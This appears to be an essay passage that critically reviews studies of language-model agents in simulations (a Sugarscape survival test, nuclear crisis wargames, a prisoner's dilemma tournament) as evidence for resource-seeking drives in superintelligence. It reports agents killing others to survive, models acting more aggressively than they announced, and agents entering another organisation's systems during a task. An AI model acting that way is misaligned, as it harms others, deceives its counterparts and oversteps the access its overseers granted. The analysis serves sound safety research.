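Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Each agent uses energy whether it moves or waits, and dies when it runs out. It can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but set no goal.

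In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but all the percentages fit six per model, so 83.3% would mean five out of six.

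They then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. With six trials each, GPT-4o would have gone from five attacks to one. If the sentence made no difference, a drop that large would still happen about 4% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when the danger was only a game. It could equally mean that the model acts out whatever story the instructions suggest.

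They also report that larger models were more aggressive, but their results support this only weakly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test. In another test, agents had to cross a deadly poison zone to collect treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. GPT-4o went ahead in only a third of trials, although it always completed the task when there was a safe path. The three models that always obeyed put their task above their own survival, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a survival instinct.

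A less dramatic result bears more directly on expansion. In a larger world with two rich patches of energy, agents running GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty and could no longer reproduce, while agents running GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents look satiable and the GPT-4o agents look a little like expanding ones, although exploring a grid is very different from taking control of it.

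In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in conflict, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

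Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

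GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Payne concedes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the pattern resembles the logic of preventive war.

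If these games are a guide, AI systems won't necessarily find the bargains that are available in Fearon's model. But every game ended with a winner, and an AI model that treats a crisis as a contest may not try to compromise. The AI models also had to rely on each other's announcements. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels of escalation, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Two superintelligences that could inspect each other's code might not have to rely on announcements.

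Models also differ in simpler games. Payne describes an earlier tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them.

Outside such games, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had entered another organisation's systems while pursuing an assigned task. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot more than anything in the simulations does, because the agents took something others held in order to achieve a different goal.

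All of this is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of people who fight to survive, and Payne's models were trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy. A superintelligence might learn mainly from its own successes and failures, and lose these habits or acquire others. A stable maximiser's willingness to kill also shouldn't change because of one sentence about a game. The variety among models does suggest that training strongly influences how an AI system treats its neighbours, and that neither peace nor aggression is automatic.

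The simulations also mostly test how agents behave under scarcity, as when two of them are starving, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require scarcity. A better test would give agents far more than their task needs and see whether they keep taking more, first from empty ground and then from a neighbour who cannot fight back. If they did so across many different tasks, however the instructions described the situation, that would be evidence for a general drive to acquire resources.
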